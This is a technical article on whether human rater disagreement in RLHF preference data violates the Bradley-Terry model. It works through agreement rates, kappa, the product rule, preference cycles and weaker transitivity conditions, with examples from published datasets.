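# Rater Disagreement and Real Violations of the Bradley-Terry Model in RLHF Preference Data

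## The Bradley-Terry model in RLHF and what would count as breaking it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Raters compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgements so that it gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of tournaments and taste tests in which the difference between two responses' scores sets the odds that a rater picks one over the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models.

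Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Does agreement on only about two thirds of pairs mean the reward model's premise is false?

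The Bradley-Terry model treats choices as probabilistic, so it predicts a fair amount of disagreement even when it holds. The agreement rate (the chance that two judgements of the same pair pick the same response) therefore cannot show on its own whether preference data violate the model.

### From comparisons to scores

The simplest way to collect preference data is to show someone two responses and ask them to choose one. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest response, or the more harmful one when their task was to attack the model. OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split every ranking into all of its pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave thirty-six. Both methods produce a list of records, each with a prompt, a winning response and a losing one.

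For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model sets

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r(A)$ is the score of A. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A, $\log[P/(1-P)]$, equal the score gap $r(A) - r(B)$. A gap of 0 means a 50-50 choice, a gap of 1 gives A 73% of the choices, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, which is why the InstructGPT researchers had to fix the level by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstration responses averaged zero.

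Developers find the scores by minimising a loss over the $N$ labelled pairs, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big).$$

Suppose 100 raters judge one pair and 65 pick A. The loss on those labels is smallest where $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.65$, at a gap of $\log(65/35)$, or about 0.62. Beyond that point, a larger gap lowers the loss on the 65 labels for A but raises it by more on the other 35. If all 100 raters had picked A, there would be no dissenting labels to show how strong the preference is, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

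Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, uses the same loss. It only replaces the score gap with a difference of log-probability ratios from the language model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows. Doubts about Bradley-Terry therefore also apply to direct preference optimization.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) credits Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the Bradley-Terry formula, in 1929, for chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 and applied it to taste tests. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice among any number of options, which is why it is sometimes called "Bradley-Terry-Luce".

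### A label, a probability and a score

In this literature, "preference" can mean a label, a choice probability or a score, and writers often switch between these meanings when they argue about Bradley-Terry. A label records that one rater picked A over B on one occasion. The choice probability is the long-run share of judgements that would favour A if raters kept judging the pair. The score is an unobserved number used in the model to explain the choice probabilities of many pairs at once.

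The gap between labels and probabilities matters more because most datasets don't have many labels per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. A single label can't show whether the chosen response would be preferred 95% of the time or 55%. The reward model infers that probability from other pairs with similar responses.

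Three labels can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) even when the probabilities behind them don't, so a cycle in the labels doesn't by itself show that the Bradley-Terry model is violated. If the three responses have equal scores and the judgements are independent, the labels form a cycle one time in four.

The formula also doesn't specify where the variation comes from. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a random utility model, meaning any model in which each option receives a randomly drawn utility and the rater picks the highest. Here the utility of a response is its score plus a random term. If the random terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In the main version of Sun and colleagues' model, each rater would give the same answer every time, but raters have different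 biases, and the randomness comes from which rater is drawn from the population. With the right distribution of biases, this gives the same formula. Pooled choice probabilities are therefore not enough to distinguish the two accounts, though asking the same person the same question twice might be.

Some researchers doubt that every label reflects a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a quantifiable weak preference (a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.1) and that training on it can be defensible. They worry about answers from people who have no view, and about choices that depend on wording or presentation order, because a random utility model does not distinguish either from a weak preference. Their worry seems right, but it concerns what the labels mean, not whether Bradley-Terry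 fits them. If raters tossed a fair coin for every pair, their choices would fit the model perfectly, with all scores equal, even though the dataset would contain no information about preferences.

### Why one pair cannot refute the model

Take any pair whose choice probability $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Set $r(B) = 0$ and $r(A) = \log[p/(1-p)]$, and the formula returns $p$ exactly. A 51–49 split needs a gap of 0.04 and a 99–1 split a gap of 4.6. No split is out of reach, however even, so no amount of disagreement over a single pair can count against the model. (A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite gap, but a large finite one comes as close as anyone likes.)

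The same goes for a whole dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, because each pair's gap can be set independently of the others. RLHF datasets usually have roughly this structure, so many of them could not reveal a violation however their raters labeled the pairs. A particular network might still fit the labels badly, but that would be due to the network and not evidence of a violation.

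Once the same responses appear in several pairs, the data can violate the model, meaning that no assignment of one score per response can reproduce the choice probabilities. With $t$ responses there are $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, each with a probability that could in principle be anything, but only $t-1$ score gaps to adjust. Bradley gives the difference, $(t-1)(t-2)/2$, as the number of restrictions that the data could break, which is none for two responses, one for three, three for four, and 28 for nine. If A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. If A also beat C only 65% of the time, no scores would reproduce all three probabilities, though each pair would look ordinary on its own.

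An old taste test shows that people can disagree on every pair and still fit the Bradley-Terry model. Tasters compared four versions of a product 372 times, covering five of the six possible pairs. They split on every pair, from about 60–40 on the closest to 81–19 on the most lopsided. The model derives all five win probabilities from three score gaps, so it places two restrictions on them. Bradley found that the data met these restrictions to within sampling error. For example, one version won 28 of its 140 comparisons with another, and the fitted model gave 24. In his experience of food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted. When it failed, he often found that some items had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the judgements whenever those items came up.

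InstructGPT's rankings of up to nine responses are in one way a richer source of such restrictions, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. But those pairs all come from one order, so they can never contain a cycle. Several people would have to rank the same responses before the shares preferring each one in a pair could be inconsistent with every set of scores.

The remaining way to catch the model out is to change the size of the menu. In the form that Luce gave it, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out among a dozen or more derivations, the chance of choosing option $i$ from a set $S$ is

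$$P_S(i) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r(k)}}.$$

The odds of choosing A over B are then $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$, whatever other options are in the set. If people split 65–35 between A and B when those are the only options, but those who choose A or B split evenly when C is added, no single set of scores fits both cases.

### What a developer assumes by using it

A developer who minimises the loss above assumes that each response to a given prompt has a single score. That score combines accuracy, tone, length and whatever else raters care about, and it doesn't depend on which other response is in the comparison. These assumptions are stronger than the claim that people prefer better responses.

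The Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds to add along a chain of comparisons, a property called the product rule. This is a stronger requirement than giving each response a single score. L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model also gives each item a single position on a scale, but it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, so the log-odds do not add exactly. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, so a small failure of the product rule might matter little.

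The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another don't depend on what other responses are available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, but the loss treats each pair as if the labeler had seen only those two.

Finally, the same probabilities hold for every rater, because the loss has no term for who made the judgement. A developer can take this to mean that each rater's choices follow the formula with the same scores, or only that the pool's overall shares follow it, however much individuals differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes a middle position, keeping the formula for each type of person but giving each type its own scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the pooled formula as a social-choice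 assumption once labelers differ, because fitting one set of scores to people who want different things amounts to a rule for weighing them against each other.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains a small example of disagreement hidden by pooling. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judged every pair five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. By an approximate test, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the judges less than 2% of the time. In the pooled data, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Anyone with only the pooled counts would have missed the disagreement, and people working with RLHF data are often in that position. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of annotator pools, had to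 exclude PRISM because it has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 because it comes with aggregated scores and no annotator identities.

Recent papers do not always distinguish disagreement among raters from a failure of the Bradley-Terry formula itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, states the Bradley-Terry assumption and then lists intransitivity and annotator heterogeneity together as ways in which human data violate it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises two separate objections. The first is that a single reward strongly restricts the structure of preferences, and the second is that annotators may differ, so one reward model cannot always represent them all.

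Intransitivity belongs on Raheja and Pochhi's list, provided the cycle is in the choice probabilities and not just in a few labels. Whether heterogeneity belongs there depends on how the raters' tastes are distributed. The assumption as they write it has no term for the individual rater, so it is a claim about the pool, and the derivation by Sun and colleagues describes a pool of raters who all differ but whose combined choices satisfy it exactly. In support of including heterogeneity, Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator. That limits what a developer can learn from the data, but it does not show that the pooled probabilities break the formula.

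## How much rater disagreement the model itself predicts

Let $p$ be the choice probability for response A over response B. Two independent judgements of that pair agree when both pick A, which has probability $p^2$, or when both pick B, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. The agreement rate is therefore

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

Agreement between two raters rises slowly as a preference gets clearer, because it depends on the square of the split's distance from 50–50. A 60–40 split gives 52% agreement, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An 80–20 split gives 68%, and even a 90–10 split gives only 82%.

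Turning the formula round gives the choice probability on the favoured side,

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2},$$

and the Bradley-Terry score gap is then $\log[p/(1-p)]$. If every pair in a dataset had the same gap, 73% agreement would mean a choice probability of 0.84 and a gap of 1.65. Agreement of 63% would mean a probability of 0.755 and a gap of 1.13. OpenAI and Anthropic reported rates close to these two in their early RLHF papers, and neither gap is at all unusual.

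Real datasets contain both close and lopsided pairs, and the average agreement rate doesn't show the mix. Suppose raters have no preference on half of the pairs ($p = 0.50$) and a strong one on the other half ($p = 0.95$). Two raters agree on 50% of the first half and 90.5% of the second, or about 70% overall. Agreement would also be about 70% if every pair split 82–18.

The mixture matters when a developer judges a reward model by its accuracy. A perfect reward model, which names the favoured response in every pair, would match 82% of the labels in the equal-gap dataset but only 72.5% in the mixed one, because the mixed dataset includes coin-toss pairs whose labels no model can predict. In general, if two raters agree at rate $a$, the best possible accuracy on single labels is between $a$ (when every pair is either a coin toss or unanimous) and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$ (when all gaps are equal).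 For 63% agreement the range is 63% to 75.5%, so a reward model that gets 70% of the labels right might already be close to the best possible accuracy.

The same arithmetic explains a result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. A single crowdworker sometimes picks the less popular response, whereas a good reward model always favours the popular one, so the model agrees more often with anyone who roughly shares the crowd's preferences.

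### Agreement corrected for chance

Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_e}{1 - a_e},$$

where $a_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept to their usual mix of labels but ignored the items. When the interface shows the two responses in random order, each position wins about half the time, so $a_e = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2a - 1$. Agreement of 63% becomes a kappa of 0.26, and 73% becomes 0.46.

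The Bradley-Terry model predicts those values for preferences at moderate gaps, though they would be poor for a task with right answers. If all pairs have the same gap, kappa is $(2p-1)^2$, so raters who favour one response by about three to one will produce a kappa of 0.26 however carefully they work.

| Agreement rate | Kappa (balanced labels) | Choice probability | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
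| 55% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.89 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.89 |

The last three columns assume that all pairs have the same gap, except that the kappa column holds for any mixture.

The formula for converting agreement to kappa assumes balanced labels, so it can be badly wrong when one label dominates. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of items. Both used the same label for nearly every item, so they would have agreed on 97.77% by chance, and kappa was −0.010. The formula for balanced labels would have given 0.955.

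It doesn't apply to weighted kappas either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, reports a kappa of 0.890, but this isn't directly comparable to the agreement figures in the early RLHF papers because it uses quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size on the rating scale. Two raters one step either side of the midpoint count as nearly agreeing, even though they picked different responses.

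Filtering can raise agreement too. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in which annotators rated responses from 0 to 4, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several quality measures. One of them was to collect up to five ratings and keep the three that agreed most. If five annotators with no preference chose at random between two responses, this filter would always produce perfect agreement, because at least three of them would make the same choice. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it is still present.

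### Agreement rates in published datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI RLHF project on summarising Reddit posts, reports that labelers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On summaries from a single baseline model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers, who wrote the instructions, agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These rates exclude comparisons in which either person expressed indifference, so they probably overstate agreement slightly.

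InstructGPT's 72.6% was the rate among labelers who had passed a screening test and whose work went into the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports on a second group from the same vendors, hired without the test, who agreed 77.3% of the time. If carelessness caused most of the disagreement, the screened group should have done better. (The two groups may not have judged equally close pairs, so this is suggestive at best.)

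Anthropic's 63% is harder to interpret than the OpenAI figures because it measures agreement between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. If researchers pick A with probability $p$ and crowdworkers with probability $q$, they agree at rate $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. This rate can be low because the groups have different preferences, even if the members of each group mostly agree with one another. The figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons, so from sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 68%, and the equal-gap estimate from 0.8 to 1.4. Anthropic's researchers called the agreement poor compared with OpenAI's. They had not selected crowdworkers for agreement, whereas OpenAI had kept only labelers who met an agreement threshold. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it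 than on the full test set.

Agreement rates in later datasets are much the same. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four annotations per pair and compared each annotator with the others. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task types. The students who annotated pairs for *RMB* (2024), a reward-model benchmark, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. For *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed close to 80% of the time on 300 randomly chosen samples.

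The rate was no higher in *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), where seven people compared videos from six generators. Mean agreement was 66.9% across 2,696 judgements. The Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to those judgements still sorted the generators into three clearly separate tiers, because each generator took part in hundreds of comparisons.

### Two triples

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the model holds. Take two imaginary sets of three responses, with these choice probabilities:

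| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Average agreement | Can any scores reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close triple | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.599 | 51% | Yes |
| Cyclic triple | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | No |

In the close triple, a 55–45 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. Two such gaps add up to 0.4, which gives A 59.9% of the choices against C, as in the table. Scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 reproduce all three probabilities. The agreement rate of 51% would make most people think the raters were guessing.

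In the cyclic triple, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 95% of judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two results imply that A beats C in 99.7% of judgements, but A loses 95% of them. If a developer fits the model to equal numbers of labels on each pair, all three responses get the same score, because each wins one pairing and loses the other by the same margin. The fitted model then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, even though the raters are nearly unanimous.

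A developer who removed low-agreement pairs to make the data fit the Bradley-Terry model better would therefore discard the triple that fits it perfectly and keep the one that violates it.

### Whether disagreement gathers where gaps are small

The agreement rate can still be of some use, because the model predicts that raters should disagree most on pairs with small gaps and least on pairs with large ones. Checking this requires an indication of the gap's size that does not come from the same votes.

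In OpenAI's summarisation project, the researchers knew where each summary came from. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries were random samples from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other was written by a person. If all pairs within each group had the same reward gap, the Bradley-Terry model would put those gaps at 1.2 and 2.1 respectively.

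Ties give similar evidence. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, where voters can also declare a tie. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among pairs whose decisive votes split 60–40 or closer. Across all pairs, the tie rate correlated at −0.575 with the size of the winning margin. The higher median probably comes from a few pairs, since only 6 of the 34 in Lee's main sample were that close. The margins also combine votes on many prompts, so a near-even total could include some prompts on which voters had strong preferences. Still, ties were more common where the other votes were closely split, as one would expect if small margins reflect small gaps in quality.

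Preference strength is a third sign, though the best-controlled result is weak. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) held out one HelpSteer3 annotator's vote at a time and tested whether the strength of the other annotators' preference predicted it. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when they preferred a response slightly and 100% of the time when they preferred it strongly, a difference of 3.65 points (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3).

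But this test only included votes for which the remaining annotators all picked the same response, which excludes much of the disagreement. Only about 118 of the 7,165 held-out votes were for the other response. Filtering might also explain part of the difference. If HelpSteer3 was filtered to keep the ratings closest to one another, as HelpSteer2 was, a dissenting vote could remain alongside two votes for "slightly better" but would probably be removed alongside two for "much better". A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found a difference in the same direction as the HelpSteer3 result. After three days, people repeated their own choice 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better and 58.6% of the time if they had called it only slightly better.

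Anthropic tested the shape of the relationship more directly by grouping held-out comparisons by its reward model's fitted score gap and plotting how often the higher-scoring response won. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the results lay very close to the Bradley-Terry curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, with the higher-scoring response winning somewhat more often than predicted. These results are good evidence that graded preferences lie behind the labels, but much weaker evidence for the product rule, because a group of comparisons can match the curve on average while individual pairs fall above and below it.

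Disagreement could be concentrated at small gaps even if most of it doesn't come from pairs where either choice is equally likely. In OpenAI's summarisation project, replacing a single label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. If all gaps were equal and the researchers shared the labelers' choice probabilities, agreement should have risen to 78%. If half of the pairs were equally likely to go either way and the rest were nearly unanimous, it should have risen only to 73%, because voting doesn't raise agreement on evenly split pairs. The observed rise suggests that labelers had moderate preferences on many pairs. However, it was measured on the subset with enough repeated labels, and a few points of sampling error could make the two cases hard to distinguish.

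This would also explain why OpenAI's attempts to clean the data mostly failed, since a label from a 60–40 pair carries little information but isn't an error. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse. Dropping the workers with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

### Splits that hide a real difference

An even split might also mean that raters failed to notice a difference they would have cared about. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that did not work, and the researchers did not expect the crowdworkers to check facts. If half of the raters on a pair favour the answer with the invented link, the Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same score, though few people would say they are equally good.

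Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this objection into a formula. The log-odds of a choice become

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a rater would see after proper consideration, $\beta \ge 0$ is how much of that difference the rater picks up with limited attention, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to value, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. A comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value ($\Delta$ is small) or because the rater misses most of a large difference ($\Delta$ is large but $\beta$ is near zero). A 55–45 split has log-odds of about 0.2. If $\eta = 0$, that could come from a value difference of 0.2 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) or a difference of 4 with very little attention ($\beta = 0.05$).

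Xing proves that comparison labels alone cannot separate the responses' values from the attention levels $\beta$ and leans $\eta$. For any choice of values and attention levels, the formula reproduces every choice probability exactly if $\eta$ is set to the observed log-odds minus $\beta\Delta$ for each pair. Even with no leans ($\eta = 0$), any values that put the majority's favourite ahead in every pair still fit, with $\beta$ equal to the log-odds divided by $\Delta$. We can then tell from the labels which response is better in each pair, but not by how much.

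More labels don't solve the problem. They make the estimate of the log-odds more precise, but any split of those log-odds into attention and value fits equally well. Even when $\beta$ is known, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to learn which response is better, because the information in each label shrinks with $\beta^2$.

If attention is the same for every pair and there is no lean, the choice probabilities still satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Every score is the true value multiplied by $\beta$, so the scores are in the correct order but the gaps between them are all too small.

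Uneven attention can do real damage. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the others. At the strength where A beats both B and C 60% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time. The better response wins every pair, yet no scores fit, because the model requires A to beat C about 92% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of labels on each pair ranks B above A. (Xing also finds a small departure from the model in Chatbot Arena votes, though uneven attention is only one possible cause.)

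Separating close pairs from hidden differences requires a measurement besides the label. Xing suggests response time, based on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was nearer a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information per judgement about the size of the difference, which is very little but more than the 0.0001 bits carried by the choice. The task also had no hidden differences such as an invented link. A rater who never thinks to click the link may answer quickly and confidently, so response times might miss the cases that matter most.

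A more direct check is to have raters judge a sample of evenly split pairs again more carefully, with more time or with the factual claims already checked. If the split stays near 50–50, the responses probably are close. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed with each other, compared with 65% to 80% on those they judged alone. Some of that rise may come from researchers noticing what they had missed, but some surely comes from researchers persuading each other. Judgements made after a discussion are also no longer independent, so the agreement formula does not apply to them.

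## Which patterns across three responses the model forbids

Under the Bradley-Terry model, any two of the choice probabilities among three responses determine the third. The log-odds of A over B equal $r(A) - r(B)$, and those of B over C equal $r(B) - r(C)$. In the sum of the two, $r(B)$ cancels and leaves $r(A) - r(C)$, which is the log-odds of A over C:

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}} = \log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}.$$

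Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, hence the name "product rule". If A beats B 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3. If B also beats C 70% of the time, the odds of A over C must be 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.44. A must therefore beat C with a probability of about 0.845, and either a higher or a lower figure would violate the model.

The log-odds of C over A are the negative of those of A over C, so the rule holds exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. This total is called the cycle sum. If A beat C only 70% of the time in the example, the cycle sum would be 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85.

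Xing proves that, for any number of responses, if every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, scores that reproduce the probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. The cancellation above shows that the sums must be zero if such scores exist. For the converse, the proof gives one response a score of 0 and scores each of the others by adding up the log-odds along a path of comparisons from it to the first. Every path gives the same total, because if two differed, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum. The difference between the scores of any compared pair therefore equals the log-odds of that pair.

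When the data cover every pair, checking every triangle is enough. The sum of log-odds around A, B, C and D equals the sum around A, B and C plus the sum around A, C and D, because the A–C comparison enters once in each direction and cancels. When some pairs are missing, longer loops need checking too. Four responses compared only in a ring (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A) contain no triangle, but the preferences among them can still violate the model.

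Two responses' scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects the responses. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the model's predictions for those comparisons. We therefore can't determine from the raters' labels alone whether an answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than an answer to another.

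### Cycles among single labels

The product rule constrains probabilities, so the labels in a dataset can form a cycle even when the model holds exactly. Suppose one rater judges each pair in the example where the model holds, preferring A to B with probability 0.70, B to C with probability 0.70, and A to C with probability 0.845. The labels come out as A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.155, or 7.6%. They form the opposite cycle with probability 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.845, which is also 7.6%. The total probability of a cycle is therefore 15.2%.

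Writing $w$ for $e^{r}$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{2\,w_A w_B w_C}{(w_A+w_B)(w_B+w_C)(w_C+w_A)}.$$

The model predicts the most cycles, one in four, when all three responses have equal scores. If A beats B and B beats C at the same rate, it predicts cycles 22% of the time when that rate is 60%, 7.5% when it is 80%, and 2% when it is 90%. These figures assume that the three pairs were judged separately, not extracted from one ranking.

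The model also predicts that the two directions of a cycle are equally likely. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that this is Luce's form of the product rule, $p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{AC}\,p_{CB}\,p_{BA}$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sides is the cycle sum. If A beat each of the others 70% of the time and B beat C 70% of the time, one cycle would appear in 14.7% of label triples and its reverse in 6.3%. The 21% total is below the model's maximum, so only the imbalance would reveal the violation, and detecting it takes repeated labels on the same three responses.

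The total number of cycles is a traditional measure of consistency, and its classical baseline is a set of comparisons decided by coin flips. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) credits Kendall and Smith with proposing it. The count measures how well a ranking summarises the labels, but it is a poor test of Bradley-Terry. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* that in a full round robin with one label per pair, the share of cyclic triples can't go much above a quarter once there are many items. Bradley-Terry treats comparisons between items with equal scores as coin flips, which produce a quarter on average, so even the most cyclic set of labels has hardly more cycles than the model predicts for such items.

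A cycle count below the maximum isn't evidence for or against the model either. In a full round robin, the count depends only on how many comparisons each response won, and a Bradley-Terry fit uses only those same win totals. Two sets of labels with the same win totals therefore get the same scores and contain the same number of three-response cycles, whether or not the model holds.

Most cycles come from items with similar scores. In one simulation by Pokharel and colleagues, 30 items have scores spaced 0.3 apart. Three neighbouring items form a cycle about 23% of the time, but the rate across all triples is only about 4%, because most triples include a pair whose scores are far apart. As items are added at the same spacing, the share of triples that form cycles falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of items.

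Pokharel and colleagues then had language models compare homeless households and emergency patients by priority, and found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about constant as the number of items grew. They call this qualitatively different from Bradley-Terry, but the constant share is not evidence against the model. They varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one collection of comparisons, and a random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the whole collection under any model. In the simulated case, by contrast, each added item widens the range of scores.

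### Weaker conditions than the product rule

How much a violation matters depends on which weaker conditions still hold. Three are in common use, and they apply when A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at a rate at least as high as the smaller of those two rates, and strong stochastic transitivity requires a rate at least as high as the larger. The product rule implies the strong condition, which implies the moderate, which implies the weak. Results that He and Natenzon prove or collect match each condition to a class of models.

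| Condition | A over C, if A over B is 0.60 and B over C is 0.80 | Equivalent class of models |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | exactly 0.857 | Bradley-Terry |
| Strong | at least 0.80 | One score per response, and the choice probability rises with a response's own score and falls with its rival's ("simple scalability") |
| Moderate | at least 0.60 | The score gap divided by a difficulty of comparison that behaves like a distance ("moderate utility") |
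| Weak | at least 0.50 | The score gap divided by any difficulty of comparison ("weak utility") |

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with probability 0.90. This satisfies strong transitivity, since the last figure is no smaller than the other two. But two odds of 9 multiply to 81, so the Bradley-Terry model requires 0.988 for A over C. (He and Natenzon's version of the strong condition is slightly stricter and would require A to beat C more than 90% of the time. A figure of 0.91 would satisfy both versions, and it is still far from 0.988.)

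Careless rating could produce win rates across three responses that violate the Bradley-Terry model. If raters all consider A better than B and B better than C, but click at random on one comparison in five, the better response wins 90% of the time in every pair. One score per response could still describe these preferences, but the model's logistic curve can't fit the win rates because it has no ceiling at 90%. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fitted model would rank the responses correctly but predict that A beats B about 84% of the time, B beats C about 84% and A beats C about 96%.

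By itself, a failure of the product rule therefore rules out only the logistic form. Other curves predict different rates for A over C. If A is preferred to B and B to C at rates of 0.90 each, the predicted rate for A over C is 0.995 under Thurstone's normal curve and 0.949 under a Cauchy curve, which allows for more extreme noise. If both rates are 0.70, the prediction is 0.845 under the logistic curve and 0.853 under the normal one. Telling these apart would take around 8,000 judgements of A against C, even if we knew the other two probabilities exactly.

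### When some pairs are harder to compare

Strong transitivity fails when some pairs are harder to compare than others. He and Natenzon retell an example from L. J. Savage in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out an identical bicycle with a bell added. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. In RLHF, the three options might be an answer, the same answer with a typo corrected, and an answer that takes another approach. Raters could favour the corrected copy over the original 95% of the time and still split evenly between either copy and the third answer. The Bradley-Terry model would require the corrected copy to beat the third answer 95% of the time as well.

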